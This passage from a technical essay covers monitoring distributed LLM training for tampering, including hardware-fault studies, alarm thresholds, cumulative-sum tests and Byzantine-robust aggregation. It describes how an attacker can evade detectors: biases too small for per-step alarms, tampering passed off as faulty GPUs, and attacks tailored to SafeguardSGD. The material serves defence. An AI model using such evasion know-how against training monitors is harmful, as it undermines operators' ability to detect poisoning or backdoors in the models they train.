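Restarts are frequent enough to need their own baseline. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, a 54-day run has about 470 failures. A restart can bring in different machines, change the network layout and clear a monitor's memory of recent steps. Xia and colleagues' monitor, for example, reloads an old calibration after a restart instead of the latest history. Operators should log each restart and the machines involved, and compare the steps after it with those after earlier restarts.

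Loss spikes are the hardest part of the baseline, because model design, data, settings and hardware can all cause them. ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first run and in at least five of the others, not always at the same step, and some runs had no spike. A software error would normally recur at the same point, so the engineers suspected hardware and took the affected machines offline. But the result doesn't distinguish a hardware fault from tampering, because someone who altered traffic during only some runs could produce the same pattern.

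Sites that do similar work can serve as baselines for each other. Xia and colleagues compare each worker with the median of the others at the same step, so the worker under test can't shift its own reference. A planned learning-rate change affects all the workers together and largely cancels out in this comparison. Differences in data remain, so sites that train on different languages or subjects need a record of how far apart they normally are.

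### What faulty hardware does to a model

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that gives wrong results without an error message. It matters here because it changes gradients much as a tamperer might, and researchers can study it on real machines. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerator chips) that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model on the same data at the same time. The software was deterministic and the healthy nodes all gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty node. Some faulty nodes had passed their initial tests and started failing only after being used for training.

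Ma and colleagues first examined the calculations inside each layer. After each comparison, they replaced the faulty node's results with correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. On the worst node, about 2.9% of the values in the attention calculation were wrong on average. Three nodes showed no errors in this test. Errors tended to come in bursts, and on some nodes the wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

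They then compared whole gradients. After each step, they copied the healthy node's parameters to the faulty one, so both started the next step from the same state. If g is the correct gradient and g′ the faulty node's, the relative error is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

The largest gradient error on any node at any step was 5.1% of the gradient norm, and 12 of the 15 nodes never exceeded 2%. A 5.1% error at right angles to the gradient would raise the norm by only 0.13%. The faulty node did all the computation in these experiments, whereas averaging over many workers would dilute a single worker's error.

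In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the faulty nodes and trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps. The loss curves looked the same as on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted steadily away from those trained on healthy hardware. One node computed everything correctly until about step 450, after which its weights began to drift quickly. Another produced errors throughout, with no visible effect on its loss. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption may affect training for an unknown period before any spike appears.

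The weights drifted apart at similar rates on most of the faulty nodes, even though some nodes made errors far more often, and far larger ones, than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the fault only pushes training onto a different path and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the paths apart. A simple model shows why the size of the push matters so little. Let d_t be the distance between two copies of the weights after step t, and suppose each step multiplies it by 1.02:

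d_{t+1} = 1.02 d_t

Suppose a disturbance grows by 2% per training step. One that starts a thousand times smaller than another then reaches any given size only about 350 steps after the larger one. The 2% is invented, and real drift may not grow so regularly. But if a process amplifies small differences, the final distance will depend mostly on the process and how long it has run.

A rounding difference, a failing chip and a deliberate change could therefore all leave two runs' final weights a similar distance apart, so an auditor can infer little about the cause from that distance. If a rerun produces different final weights, the auditor knows that the two runs differed at some point, but not when, how much or why. To measure the error in one step, the auditor has to start both computations from the same parameters, optimizer state and data, and reset them to a shared state before comparing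 the next step.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Most models trained on faulty nodes scored about as well as those trained on healthy ones. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on three nodes. Two runs recovered, but the third spiked near the end of training and its final model scored zero. The same node produced a model with zero accuracy on RACE, another reading task, but on OpenbookQA its loss curve matched the healthy node's and its model scored normally. Testing a machine on one task therefore doesn't show how it will behave on another.

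Apart from those failures, Ma and colleagues say that faulty hardware changed the models' answers no more than a new shuffling seed did. That holds for the three tasks they discuss in detail, but on ScienceQA, six of the faulty nodes exceeded the 14.6% disagreement caused by the new seed, and one reached 21.5%. They used only one alternative seed, so it is unclear whether these results lie outside normal variation. An auditor who wants to use disagreement as evidence should first train with several seeds.

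Two of the nodes matched the healthy hardware exactly on all six tasks, although both had failed the provider's tests. A clean rerun on a suspect machine is therefore weak evidence that the machine is sound. Extra checks can also hide a fault. One node rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared every layer, but made them at every step when they compared only gradients, probably because the extra checks left its chips less busy.

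The spikes appeared only in fine-tuning, perhaps because the pre-training runs were too short or the model too small. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable training is and which region of the loss surface it has reached. A fault that is harmless early in a run may therefore do damage later.

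### What the fault-injection studies add

Researchers can't choose when a faulty chip will fail, so several groups have simulated faults. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. The weights changed in every run, but the evaluation loss stayed close to normal for most of the faults they tested. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, measurably affected the loss.

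Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, sometimes raised the gradient norm before clipping from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Faults in the forward pass did not change the gradient norm but could cause small loss spikes or enormous attention logits, the scores that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. Attention logits normally change smoothly, so Altenbernd and colleagues consider a sudden jump in them strong evidence of corruption. They don't consider a spike in the loss or gradient norm enough on its own, because ordinary training also causes such spikes.

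When the gradient norm is infinite, clipping sets every entry of the gradient to zero, because the formula divides by the norm. The optimizer then updates the model using only its running average of past gradients, and the run loses that step's work from every site. A log of clipped norms would show a zero, which an operator could mistake for a step with a very small gradient.

One detector tracks the size of AdamW's parameter changes. It raises an alarm when that size jumps far more between two steps than it typically did during warm-up, and it becomes more sensitive if the gradient norm jumps too. After an alarm, the software recomputes the step. In the test, simulated faults raised the 60-million-parameter model's final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. The larger models also recovered. At the chosen setting, the detector raised no false alarms in runs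 without simulated faults.

Xia and colleagues found that a fault's immediate effect on the loss poorly predicts its lasting effect. Errors in the queries and keys, which the model uses to compute attention scores, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Several other kinds of forward-pass error caused a large jump in the loss that later training mostly undid. Their method therefore computes queries and keys twice. Elsewhere in the forward pass, it looks for unusual changes in the size of a layer's output. It also rescales gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a value than enlarge it.

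This protection kept the final loss of two models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, very close to that of clean runs, but its alarms missed more than half of the smallest forward-pass faults. That may be acceptable for reliability if the missed faults do little harm. It isn't safe to assume the same about missed tampering, because an attacker chooses the change for its effect and may want one that doesn't change the average loss.

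In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng and colleagues also logged every intermediate value on a faulty GPU. The first wrong value appeared well before the loss diverged, so the steps just before a spike may already be corrupted. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulates thousands of permanent GPU faults, rather than one-time errors, in three number formats ranging from 16-bit down to 8-bit.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, tested error detection in production. Their system, AEGIS, adds checksums to some calculations and uses others that the training software already performs twice. When a result looks wrong, AEGIS confirms the error by recomputing the result or checking whether the two copies match exactly. Over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure.

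| Study | Where tested | What the method watches | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 60M, 350M and 1.3B parameters, one GPU | Sudden changes in update size and gradient norm | About 1% |
| Xia and colleagues | 0.6B and 1B parameters, six GPUs | Repeated query and key calculations; size of layer outputs | 6.76% and 1.65% |
| Lei and colleagues | Production runs on about 10,000 GPUs | Checksums and calculations that the software already repeats | 0.86%, checking only a sample of some operations |

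These slowdowns depend heavily on the set-up. When Xia and colleagues tested Altenbernd's detector on their own models, it slowed training by 11% to 12% instead of 1%. This may be because the detector examines every parameter once per update, which takes a larger share of the time when batches are small. Operators should measure the slowdown on their own run before relying on a published figure.

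### Features that point to hardware

The production studies indicate how often to expect such faults. Lei and colleagues recorded 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million, which is about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. This is in line with Google's estimate for its Gemini training, cited by Ma and colleagues, of one event every week or two. Lei and colleagues' rate is probably an underestimate because their system doesn't check every operation. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as the operators removed faulty GPUs.

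Hardware faults have some recognisable features. They tend to recur on the same device, and Lei and colleagues reproduced every incident their system confirmed. In one case, the wrong values formed a regular grid in the output, and they traced the errors to a single execution unit on the chip. In another, one bit of a stored number had flipped between writing and reading. Some faulty GPUs make mistakes only in certain operations or when inputs fall in a certain range.

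Failure to reproduce an error doesn't rule out a hardware fault. Across the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from all of them to one in 100 million. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. A long record of correct work is also weak evidence against a fault, since about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation.

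Where the error arose is more informative. Lei and colleagues traced faults to computation and memory but saw none caused by communication, perhaps because the network checks for transmission errors at several levels. If a site's own record shows one value and the receiver got another, a failing GPU is unlikely to be the cause. But the machines they studied were in ByteDance's own clusters, and a link between organisations might pass through equipment with weaker checks. Software can also cause such a mismatch. AEGIS once raised an alarm that looked like hardware corruption but came from a bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

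None of these studies included an attacker. Someone who controls a machine can send values that resemble a known fault, so a pattern typical of hardware faults doesn't rule out tampering at that site. The pattern is stronger evidence of a hardware fault if an independent person reproduces the error on the same chip with trusted software.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose an operator monitors one quantity, such as the gradient norm after subtracting its usual level for that phase of training. In honest steps it varies with standard deviation σ, and the alarm goes off when it is more than 3σ too high or too low. If the noise is Gaussian (the familiar bell curve) and independent from step to step, the chance of a false alarm on a given step is about 0.0027. Over 100,000 honest steps, the expected number is

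100,000 × 0.0027 = 270

Ten independent monitors with the same threshold would produce 2,700 false alarms in total. If a run of 100,000 steps took 54 days on 10,000 GPUs, the production rate above implies about seven hardware corruptions, so a single monitor would raise about 40 false alarms for each corruption. To bring the expected number of false alarms from one monitor down to one over the whole run, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 4.4σ, and the monitor would then miss more of the small changes it was meant to find.

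Real training noise often has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, gives about 1,400 false alarms at 3σ when scaled to the same standard deviation, compared with 270 for a Gaussian. At 4.4σ, it gives about 460, compared with one for a Gaussian. Raising the threshold therefore helps much less than an operator who assumes Gaussian noise would expect, and that assumption is most misleading at the high thresholds operators use to keep alarms rare.

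Xia and colleagues' calibration shows how far from Gaussian the noise can be. For each monitored part of the model, they scored how far the most unusual worker deviated, using a median-based scale that extreme values can't easily distort. With independent Gaussian noise, the highest score in their 100 clean calibration steps would be about 3 to 4. Their published thresholds imply that the actual highest scores ranged from 4 to 10.

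The first alarm limits were the largest values from a short calibration, with an allowance for recent history. On 200 new clean steps, these limits raised false alarms on 16.5% of steps in one model and 8.5% in the other. Multiplying the limits by 2.5 eliminated these false alarms. A longer clean test produced one alarm in 1,628 steps, or about 0.06%. The largest value in a short calibration is a poor threshold because a longer run will almost certainly exceed it.

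A test without alarms also only puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If the detector raises no alarms in n honest, independent steps, the operator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For 200 steps that limit is 1.5%, which would still allow 1,500 false alarms in 100,000 steps. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 honest steps without an alarm, preferably from the same phase of training.

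Correlation between steps makes false alarms arrive in clusters, because one difficult stretch of data or one restart can raise the loss for many steps. The expected number of false alarms stays the same if σ is right, but a burst of 20 alarms may have only one cause. Correlated steps also provide less information than the same number of independent steps, so the estimate of σ is less certain.

The effect is much stronger for averages. If the correlation between steps is 0.9 and fades by the same factor with each further step, the variance of a 100-step average is about 17 times what it would be for independent steps. A limit the operator set at 3σ by assuming independence is then only about 0.7σ, and nearly half of all honest averages exceed it. Tests that accumulate evidence over many steps must account for this correlation. The same applies across sites, because five sites that share a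 batch schedule and restart together don't provide five independent readings.

False alarms are easier to tolerate if software automatically recomputes each flagged step before staff look at it. Recomputing 270 steps out of 100,000 adds 0.27% to the computation, and the heavy-tailed example adds about 1.4%. The operator can keep a sensitive threshold and have staff investigate only the steps where the recomputed result differs. The check has to run on a machine the operator trusts, since a compromised machine can return the same false result again.

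### The risk of blaming the hardware

When most alarms turn out to be harmless, staff begin to expect the next one to be harmless too. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar habit at ByteDance, where engineers first looked for software bugs when they saw a strange failure. They often spent days or weeks on this and considered hardware only after ruling everything else out. As hardware faults become better known, engineers could start to blame a "bad GPU" by default. They could then easily mistake tampering for a hardware fault, because it too can be rare, irregular and hard to reproduce.

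If staff mistake tampering for a hardware fault, the usual remedy can make the mistake worse. Replacing a GPU and restarting from a checkpoint deals with a failing chip, but it doesn't remove an intruder who controls the site's software or keys. If the tampering started before that checkpoint, the restart also preserves its effect. The alarms may stop for a while because the intruder has paused, and staff will take this as confirmation that the hardware was at fault.

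In Lei and colleagues' records, AEGIS also issued 21 warnings about unusual values that it hadn't confirmed as errors. Eleven came from GPUs whose faults the team could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over one month, and existing offline tests never reproduced the problem. Three of the remaining four came from different GPUs during warm-up, when unusual values are more common. Recording these groups separately is more careful than listing all 21 as hardware faults, which would have hidden that only 11 had a confirmed cause.

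An operator can require evidence before closing an alarm, labeling it "hardware" only if someone has reproduced the wrong value on a particular device and "instability" only if a trusted recomputation gave the same spike. All other alarms stay open as unexplained, with the gradients and checkpoints preserved. The operator can also count unexplained alarms by site and compare the counts with the expected rate. If one site's count stays high after it has replaced its GPUs, faulty chips are no longer a sufficient explanation.

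## Combining evidence across many steps and sites

Checking each training step separately can catch a sudden fault, but it easily misses a small bias that points the same way at every step. When an operator adds up many steps, random noise partly cancels while a constant bias accumulates, so the total can reveal changes that no single step would. This requires knowing which site sent each update and roughly what that site's untampered updates should look like.

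### How a small bias adds up

Suppose an operator tracks one number for a site, such as how far its update lies from the other sites' updates along a fixed direction. In honest steps, the number varies around zero with standard deviation σ, independently from step to step. Tampering moves its mean to 0.05σ. With Gaussian noise, a 3σ alarm goes off about 270 times in 100,000 honest steps and about 273 times in 100,000 altered ones, a difference too small to notice.

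After n altered steps, the bias adds up to 0.05σn, but the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is only σ√n. The ratio of the two is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the total departs from what honest steps would give on average:

z = 0.05σn / (σ√n) = 0.05√n

The z-score is 0.5 after 100 steps and 5 after 10,000. Without tampering, noise gives a z-score at least 0.5 away from zero about 62% of the time, but at least 5 away only about once in 1.7 million times. A bias half as large needs four times as many steps to reach the same z-score. Adding up steps also makes heavy-tailed noise less of a problem, because the sum of many independent values with finite variance is closer to Gaussian than the individual values are.

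### What a rule without memory cannot tell apart

Robust aggregation usually replaces the average of the updates with something closer to a median, and most such rules use only the current round's updates. In 2019, researchers showed that malicious workers could get past these rules with changes small enough to pass as gradient noise. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) recounts this result and proves that every rule that ignores earlier rounds has the same weakness.

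Their theorem assumes that a fraction f of the workers is Byzantine, which means that these workers may send anything. The bad workers can see everything the honest ones compute, and the same workers stay bad throughout. Each honest worker's gradient is correct on average, with independent noise of variance at most σ². The loss is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point and a curvature of at least μ in every direction. Under these assumptions, for any memoryless rule there is a training problem on which the final loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

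fσ² / μ

The error grows with the share of bad workers and with the noise. It also grows as μ shrinks, so a flatter loss surface allows larger errors.

The proof covers every rule whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names in each round. Suppose a tenth of the updates in every round lean in one direction. If the same tenth of the workers send them each time, the rule should discard them. But if every honest worker sends such an update one round in ten, they are ordinary noise and belong in the average. The two cases are indistinguishable once the names are shuffled, so no such rule can handle both correctly.

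The theorem describes a worst case, and Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) caution in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* against reading it as a claim that all memoryless methods fail on every problem. It also requires the number of bad workers to grow slowly with the length of the run. A run of 100,000 rounds needs about 50 bad workers, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover a run with a handful of sites. The reasoning about shuffled names still applies to runs of any size. Failure is also more worrying here because a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum is normally easy to train on.

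Median-like rules can also give wrong results when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding workers does not close that gap. They also trained a digit classifier on data in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and each of the others was rarer still. Under three popular rules, the classifier learned only the two most common digits and stopped at 75% accuracy. Gradient noise in language tasks is often heavy-tailed, so an operator who replaces the average with a median as a precaution could weaken the model on rare kinds of text.

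### Smoothing each worker's updates

The remedy of Karimireddy and colleagues is worker momentum. Each worker i sends a running average m_i of its gradients instead of the latest gradient g_i:

m_i ← β m_i + (1 − β) g_i

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. If the noise is independent between steps, its standard deviation falls to σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)), while a constant bias keeps its full size. A bias of 0.05σ is then 0.22 standard deviations of the smoothed noise with β = 0.9, a common setting, 0.7 with β = 0.99, and 2.2 with β = 0.999. A bias this small is therefore hard to detect with ordinary momentum, which is why the proof uses longer averages for longer runs.

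The server then combines the smoothed vectors by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v, shortens each worker's deviation from v to a maximum length τ, and adds the average of these deviations to v:

v ← v + (1/M) Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖)

Here M is the number of workers. However extreme a worker's vector is, it can't move the result by more than τ/M.

With worker momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the permanent error disappears. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most about

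√(σ²(1/M + f)/T)

This bound shrinks towards zero as the run continues. Adding workers reduces the 1/M part but not f. With 25 workers, increasing the share of bad workers from zero to 10% raises the sum in brackets from 0.04 to 0.14, so the bound takes 3.5 times as many rounds to reach the same value. For centred clipping, the proof covers up to 10% bad workers and contains a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to reduce. An operator can't use the proof to calculate how much protection a real run would have.

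The experimental results are more encouraging. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 25 workers, usually including five bad ones. Under the 2019 attack, every robust rule without momentum lost a lot of accuracy, including centred clipping. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and with it centred clipping came close to the accuracy of an untampered run. But these results cover only overall accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem, so recovered accuracy is not evidence that the model has no backdoor trigger.

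### Keeping a running total for each worker

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, a method that uses workers' gradient histories to decide which workers to exclude. The server adds up the gradients each worker has sent since the start of a time window. It then looks for a reference worker whose total lies within a set distance of the totals of more than half the workers. The server excludes any worker whose total is more than twice that distance from the reference worker's total, and averages the gradients of the rest.

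This works for the same reason as the z-score. Let V be the typical length of the noise in one honest gradient, and suppose a bad worker adds a constant bias of length 0.05V. After 100 steps, the bias adds up to 5V and the noise to about 10V, so the worker doesn't stand out. After 10,000 steps, the bias adds up to 500V and the noise to only about 100V. When Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the distance from the reference, it grew roughly as √t for an honest worker and in proportion to t for one that had begun to misbehave.

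SafeguardSGD keeps two totals per worker, one over a short window and one over a long window. In the experiments, the short window was one pass through the training data and the long window was six. At the end of the long window, the server can readmit all workers, so a machine that had a temporary fault can rejoin.

The guarantee holds for any share of bad workers below one half, compared with the 10% proved for centred clipping. With high probability, the server never excludes an honest worker, and a bad worker that escapes exclusion has little effect on convergence. However, the guarantee needs a stricter assumption about noise, which must never exceed a fixed bound. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this rules out even Gaussian noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that a bound on the probability of large values would be enough, though it would weaken the guarantee by logarithmic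 factors. That condition still requires extreme values to be about as rare as under a Gaussian. The noise in some clean language-model runs has much heavier tails, so an operator shouldn't rely on the guarantee that honest workers won't be excluded.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the same picture dataset with ten workers, four of them bad. Training on honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Under the 2019 attack, SafeguardSGD reached 91.8%, while none of the memoryless methods exceeded 34%. SafeguardSGD failed to catch workers that sent outdated gradients or trained on wrong labels, but these did not reduce its accuracy. It also missed an attack designed against it, which lowered accuracy to 89.3%. On a harder version of the task with 100 classes, accuracy under that attack was 60%, compared with about 68% under the 2019 attack. An undetected worker can therefore matter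 in practice even when its effect is small in the theory.

To set the distance thresholds, Allen-Zhu and colleagues first had to run the task on a worker they knew to be honest. Storage is another obstacle for large models. For Pluralis-8B, one gradient total would take about 34 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, so two totals for each of ten sites would take nearly 700 gigabytes. An auditor can avoid this by adding up sketches, which are short random projections of the gradients. If the projection stays fixed, adding the sketches gives the same result as sketching the total. The auditor should keep the projection secret from the sites.

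An operator can also keep these totals without changing how the run combines updates. This avoids the loss of accuracy that a robust aggregation rule may cause, and it records which site deviated and when. Robust aggregation limits a bad site's influence but doesn't necessarily identify the site.

### Cumulative-sum tests

A plain running total loses sensitivity if the tampering starts late, because all the earlier honest steps contribute noise. If a 0.05σ shift begins after 50,000 honest steps, the total has a z-score of only about 2 after another 10,000 steps, instead of 5. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, gets around this by discarding history that shows no sign of a change. Let x_t be the site's deviation at step t, divided by σ. The test updates a score S_t as follows:

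S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The constant k is half the smallest shift the operator wants to detect. The score tends to fall by k at each honest step and can't go below zero. After a shift of 2k, it tends to rise by k per step, and the test raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) describes the general form of the test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios. Each ratio measures how much better an observation fits the altered distribution than the honest one. For a shift in Gaussian noise, this is the same as multiplying the score above by 2k. On that scale, a threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e^h steps before a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm. The delay also grows as the honest and altered distributions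 become more alike.

Guaranteeing 100,000 honest steps per false alarm requires h = 11.5, and the test then takes about 8,400 steps to find a shift of 0.05σ. The general bound behind this guarantee is very cautious for shifts this small. A standard approximation that treats the score as a continuous random walk gives the intended false-alarm rate at h of about 4.9, with a delay of about 3,100 steps. An operator who relied on the general bound would therefore wait almost three times as long as necessary.

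The approximation can also be used to compare the cumulative test with an alarm that tests each step separately. The figures below assume independent Gaussian noise, a shift in one known direction and an average of one false alarm per 100,000 honest steps. In each row, the cumulative test uses the best k for that shift.

| Shift in the mean | Average delay, single-step alarm | Average delay, cumulative test |
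|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1,800 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.5σ | 12,000 steps | 67 steps |
| 0.2σ | 42,000 steps | 330 steps |
| 0.1σ | 64,000 steps | 1,050 steps |
| 0.05σ | 80,000 steps | 3,100 steps |

For the smallest shift, the single-step alarm takes nearly as long to fire as it would without tampering, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of tampering. The delay also affects how long an operator should keep checkpoints (saved copies of the model). If the software deletes checkpoints after 2,000 steps and the alarm fires 3,100 steps after tampering begins, there may be no copy from before the tampering.

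Operators don't know the size or direction of a shift in advance, so they have to run several cumulative tests for every site, with different values of k and in both directions. Each test adds false alarms. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) examines tests on several correlated data streams at once. It suggests running the system several times under normal conditions to find a threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is safer than adding up the individual tests' rates as if they were independent.

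### Correlated steps and a changing baseline

Correlation between steps causes false alarms in averages and also weakens the evidence for a real shift. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, as in the earlier example, the variance of a long sum is about 19 times what it would be with independent steps. The z-score for a 0.05σ shift after 10,000 steps is then about 1.15 instead of 5. Reaching 5 would take about 190,000 steps, which is longer than many whole runs.

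An operator can correct for this by subtracting 0.9 times the previous deviation from each new one. The remaining noise is independent, so the false-alarm rate returns to its intended level. But the subtraction also removes nine tenths of the shift, and the z-score after 10,000 steps is still about 1.15, which is weak evidence of a shift.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) examined noise with this kind of correlation. The cumulative-sum test performed slightly better than its main alternative, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, whatever the correlation, though both came close to the theoretical optimum. The analysis assumes that the correlation and the size of the change are known, but a training operator has to estimate the correlation from honest steps and doesn't know how large a change might be.

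Comparing each site with the median of the others removes the part of the correlation that all sites share. It also helps account for changes in the expected value during training.

A cumulative test can't distinguish tampering from an error in its baseline. Suppose an operator estimates a site's normal mean from 1,000 honest, independent steps. The estimate is typically wrong by about 0.03σ. Once the operator allows for that uncertainty, a 0.05σ shift can't produce a z-score above 1.6, however many later steps the test includes. With 10,000 steps of calibration and 10,000 of monitoring, the same shift produces a z-score of 3.5. Finding a small shift therefore requires a long period of honest training, during which the normal mean may have moved.

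If the baseline is fixed, the effects of a harmless change in training can add up and trigger a false alarm, but a baseline that follows recent values gradually shifts to include the effects of tampering. Comparing an update with a trusted recomputation of the same step avoids both problems and also removes batch noise.

### Identities that stay the same

All of these methods require a record of which worker sent each update. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers can be bad in each round, their theorem applies to every method, including those with a memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance. Memoryless rules have an advantage here in principle, because they only require a limit on the number of bad workers in each round, but in practice the 2019 attack defeated them even when identities stayed fixed.

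Open membership makes it hard to build a stable history for each participant. In Lidin and colleagues' run, participants could join and leave at any time, and each sent one update every 20 minutes, or 72 in a full day. If the mean of those 72 updates were off by 0.05 of their standard deviation, the z-score would be about 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A person who registers again under a new name also starts with a clean record, so operators have another reason to prevent double registrations, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* lists as a form of cheating.

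For sites run by known organisations, it makes sense to attach the history to the organisation as well as the machine. Otherwise, routinely replacing hardware or keys would erase months of evidence. Combining the deviations of all machines under one owner can also reveal a bias too small to see in any one machine.

### Honest sites with different data

A site that trains mostly on French text will send different updates from one that trains mostly on English. The difference persists from step to step, so it accumulates just as tampering would. If it shifts the monitored number by 0.05σ at each step, an honest site will have a combined z-score of 5 after 10,000 steps.

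Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how much this limits robust aggregation. They describe a rule by a number κ, such that the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. Let σ² be the variance from random batches and G² the part of the spread that comes from different data. The remaining error in training is proportional to κ(σ² + G²) without momentum and to κG² with it. A further factor applies when the differences between sites grow with the gradient. They also proved matching lower bounds, which show that in the worst case neither a better analysis nor more momentum removes the part due to different data.

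They saw the same pattern in a digit classifier trained by 17 honest workers. Momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging when the workers had similar data but noisy gradients, although a gap remained with or without momentum when their data was very different. Robust aggregation can therefore reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking the run.

The problem is harder when workers take turns training. Zaccone, Karimireddy and Masone (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* that when workers join in a repeating cycle, differences in their data still affect momentum. Reducing the step size over time doesn't solve this.

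Malinovsky and colleagues point out that no method can tell a malicious update from an honest one computed on different data unless something limits how much the data can differ. In one of their image experiments, where eight of 25 workers were bad, accuracy was 69% when the honest workers had very different mixtures of classes and 90% when the mixtures were nearly alike.

An operator who controls the data can assign it to sites at random. Every site then gets the same mixture on average, so differences between honest sites cancel over time. If the sites need different data, the operator can temporarily swap the data of two sites. A deviation that moves with the data has a harmless explanation, while one that stays with the site needs investigation. Neither method is possible when privacy rules or contracts prevent the data from leaving its owner.

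### Language models and infrequent exchange

Most experiments on robust aggregation use small image classifiers, but Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, with seven honest workers and two malicious ones. The server combined the workers' momentum using an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. With the Muon optimizer, perplexity per byte rose from 1.875 without an attack to 1.938 under the most damaging attack they tried. With AdamW, it rose from 2.268 to 2.358. These small increases are promising, but all the runs used the geometric median, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

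In their image experiments, plain averaging matched or beat the geometric median under mild attacks. Under a stronger attack, accuracy fell from 89% to 10% with averaging and from 88% to 37% with the geometric median. The geometric median prevented a total collapse, but the resulting model was still badly damaged.

More smoothing didn't always help. Malinovsky and colleagues varied the weight of the newest gradient in each worker's momentum during one of their attacks. Accuracy was 73% with no averaging over time and 83% with a weight of 0.3, but fell to 74% at 0.1 and 51% at 0.03. This is consistent with Ruan and colleagues' result, which concerns the error left after long training with suitably small steps. In a run of fixed length, heavy smoothing mixes in old gradients computed at parameters the model no longer has. An operator can avoid this trade-off by using long averages in a separate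 monitor and keeping the optimizer's momentum unchanged.

Long running times have also made robust rules hard to use on models with billions of parameters. Earlier methods with strong guarantees in high dimensions took time proportional to the square of the number of parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports a rule that strongly limits bias and runs in time only slightly more than proportional to the size of the input. In the paper's experiments, the rule neutralised many known attacks and lost little accuracy in runs without attacks.

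When sites exchange updates infrequently, as in DiLoCo, a monitor has far fewer observations. How much this matters depends on where the bias enters. If it affects only the finished update and amounts to 0.05 standard deviations of that update's noise, the monitor needs 10,000 updates to reach a z-score of 5, which takes 139 days at one update every 20 minutes. If the same relative bias affects each of 30 local steps, it adds up to about 0.27 standard deviations within the update, and the monitor needs about 330 updates, or less than five days. Both figures assume independent noise and sites with the same data.

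Local training also makes honest sites less alike. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the sites' copies of the model drift further apart when they train for more local steps before being combined. This drift may weaken a defence like the one in *FUSE* (2026), where the server checks each update against reference directions that it computes itself. When workers in a small digit-recognition test took five local steps instead of one, accuracy without an attack rose from 94% to 96%, but the lowest accuracy across seven attacks fell by about one percentage point. The test used one random seed, so the drop could be chance, but *FUSE* advises applying its guarantees only to small numbers of local steps.

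Compression adds noise to each update. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the incentive system for training models of up to 72 billion parameters over the internet rewards participants solely by analyzing their compressed updates. In such runs, the accumulated total of updates may be more informative than any single update, because participants add most of what compression leaves out to later updates.

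### Too few honest sites

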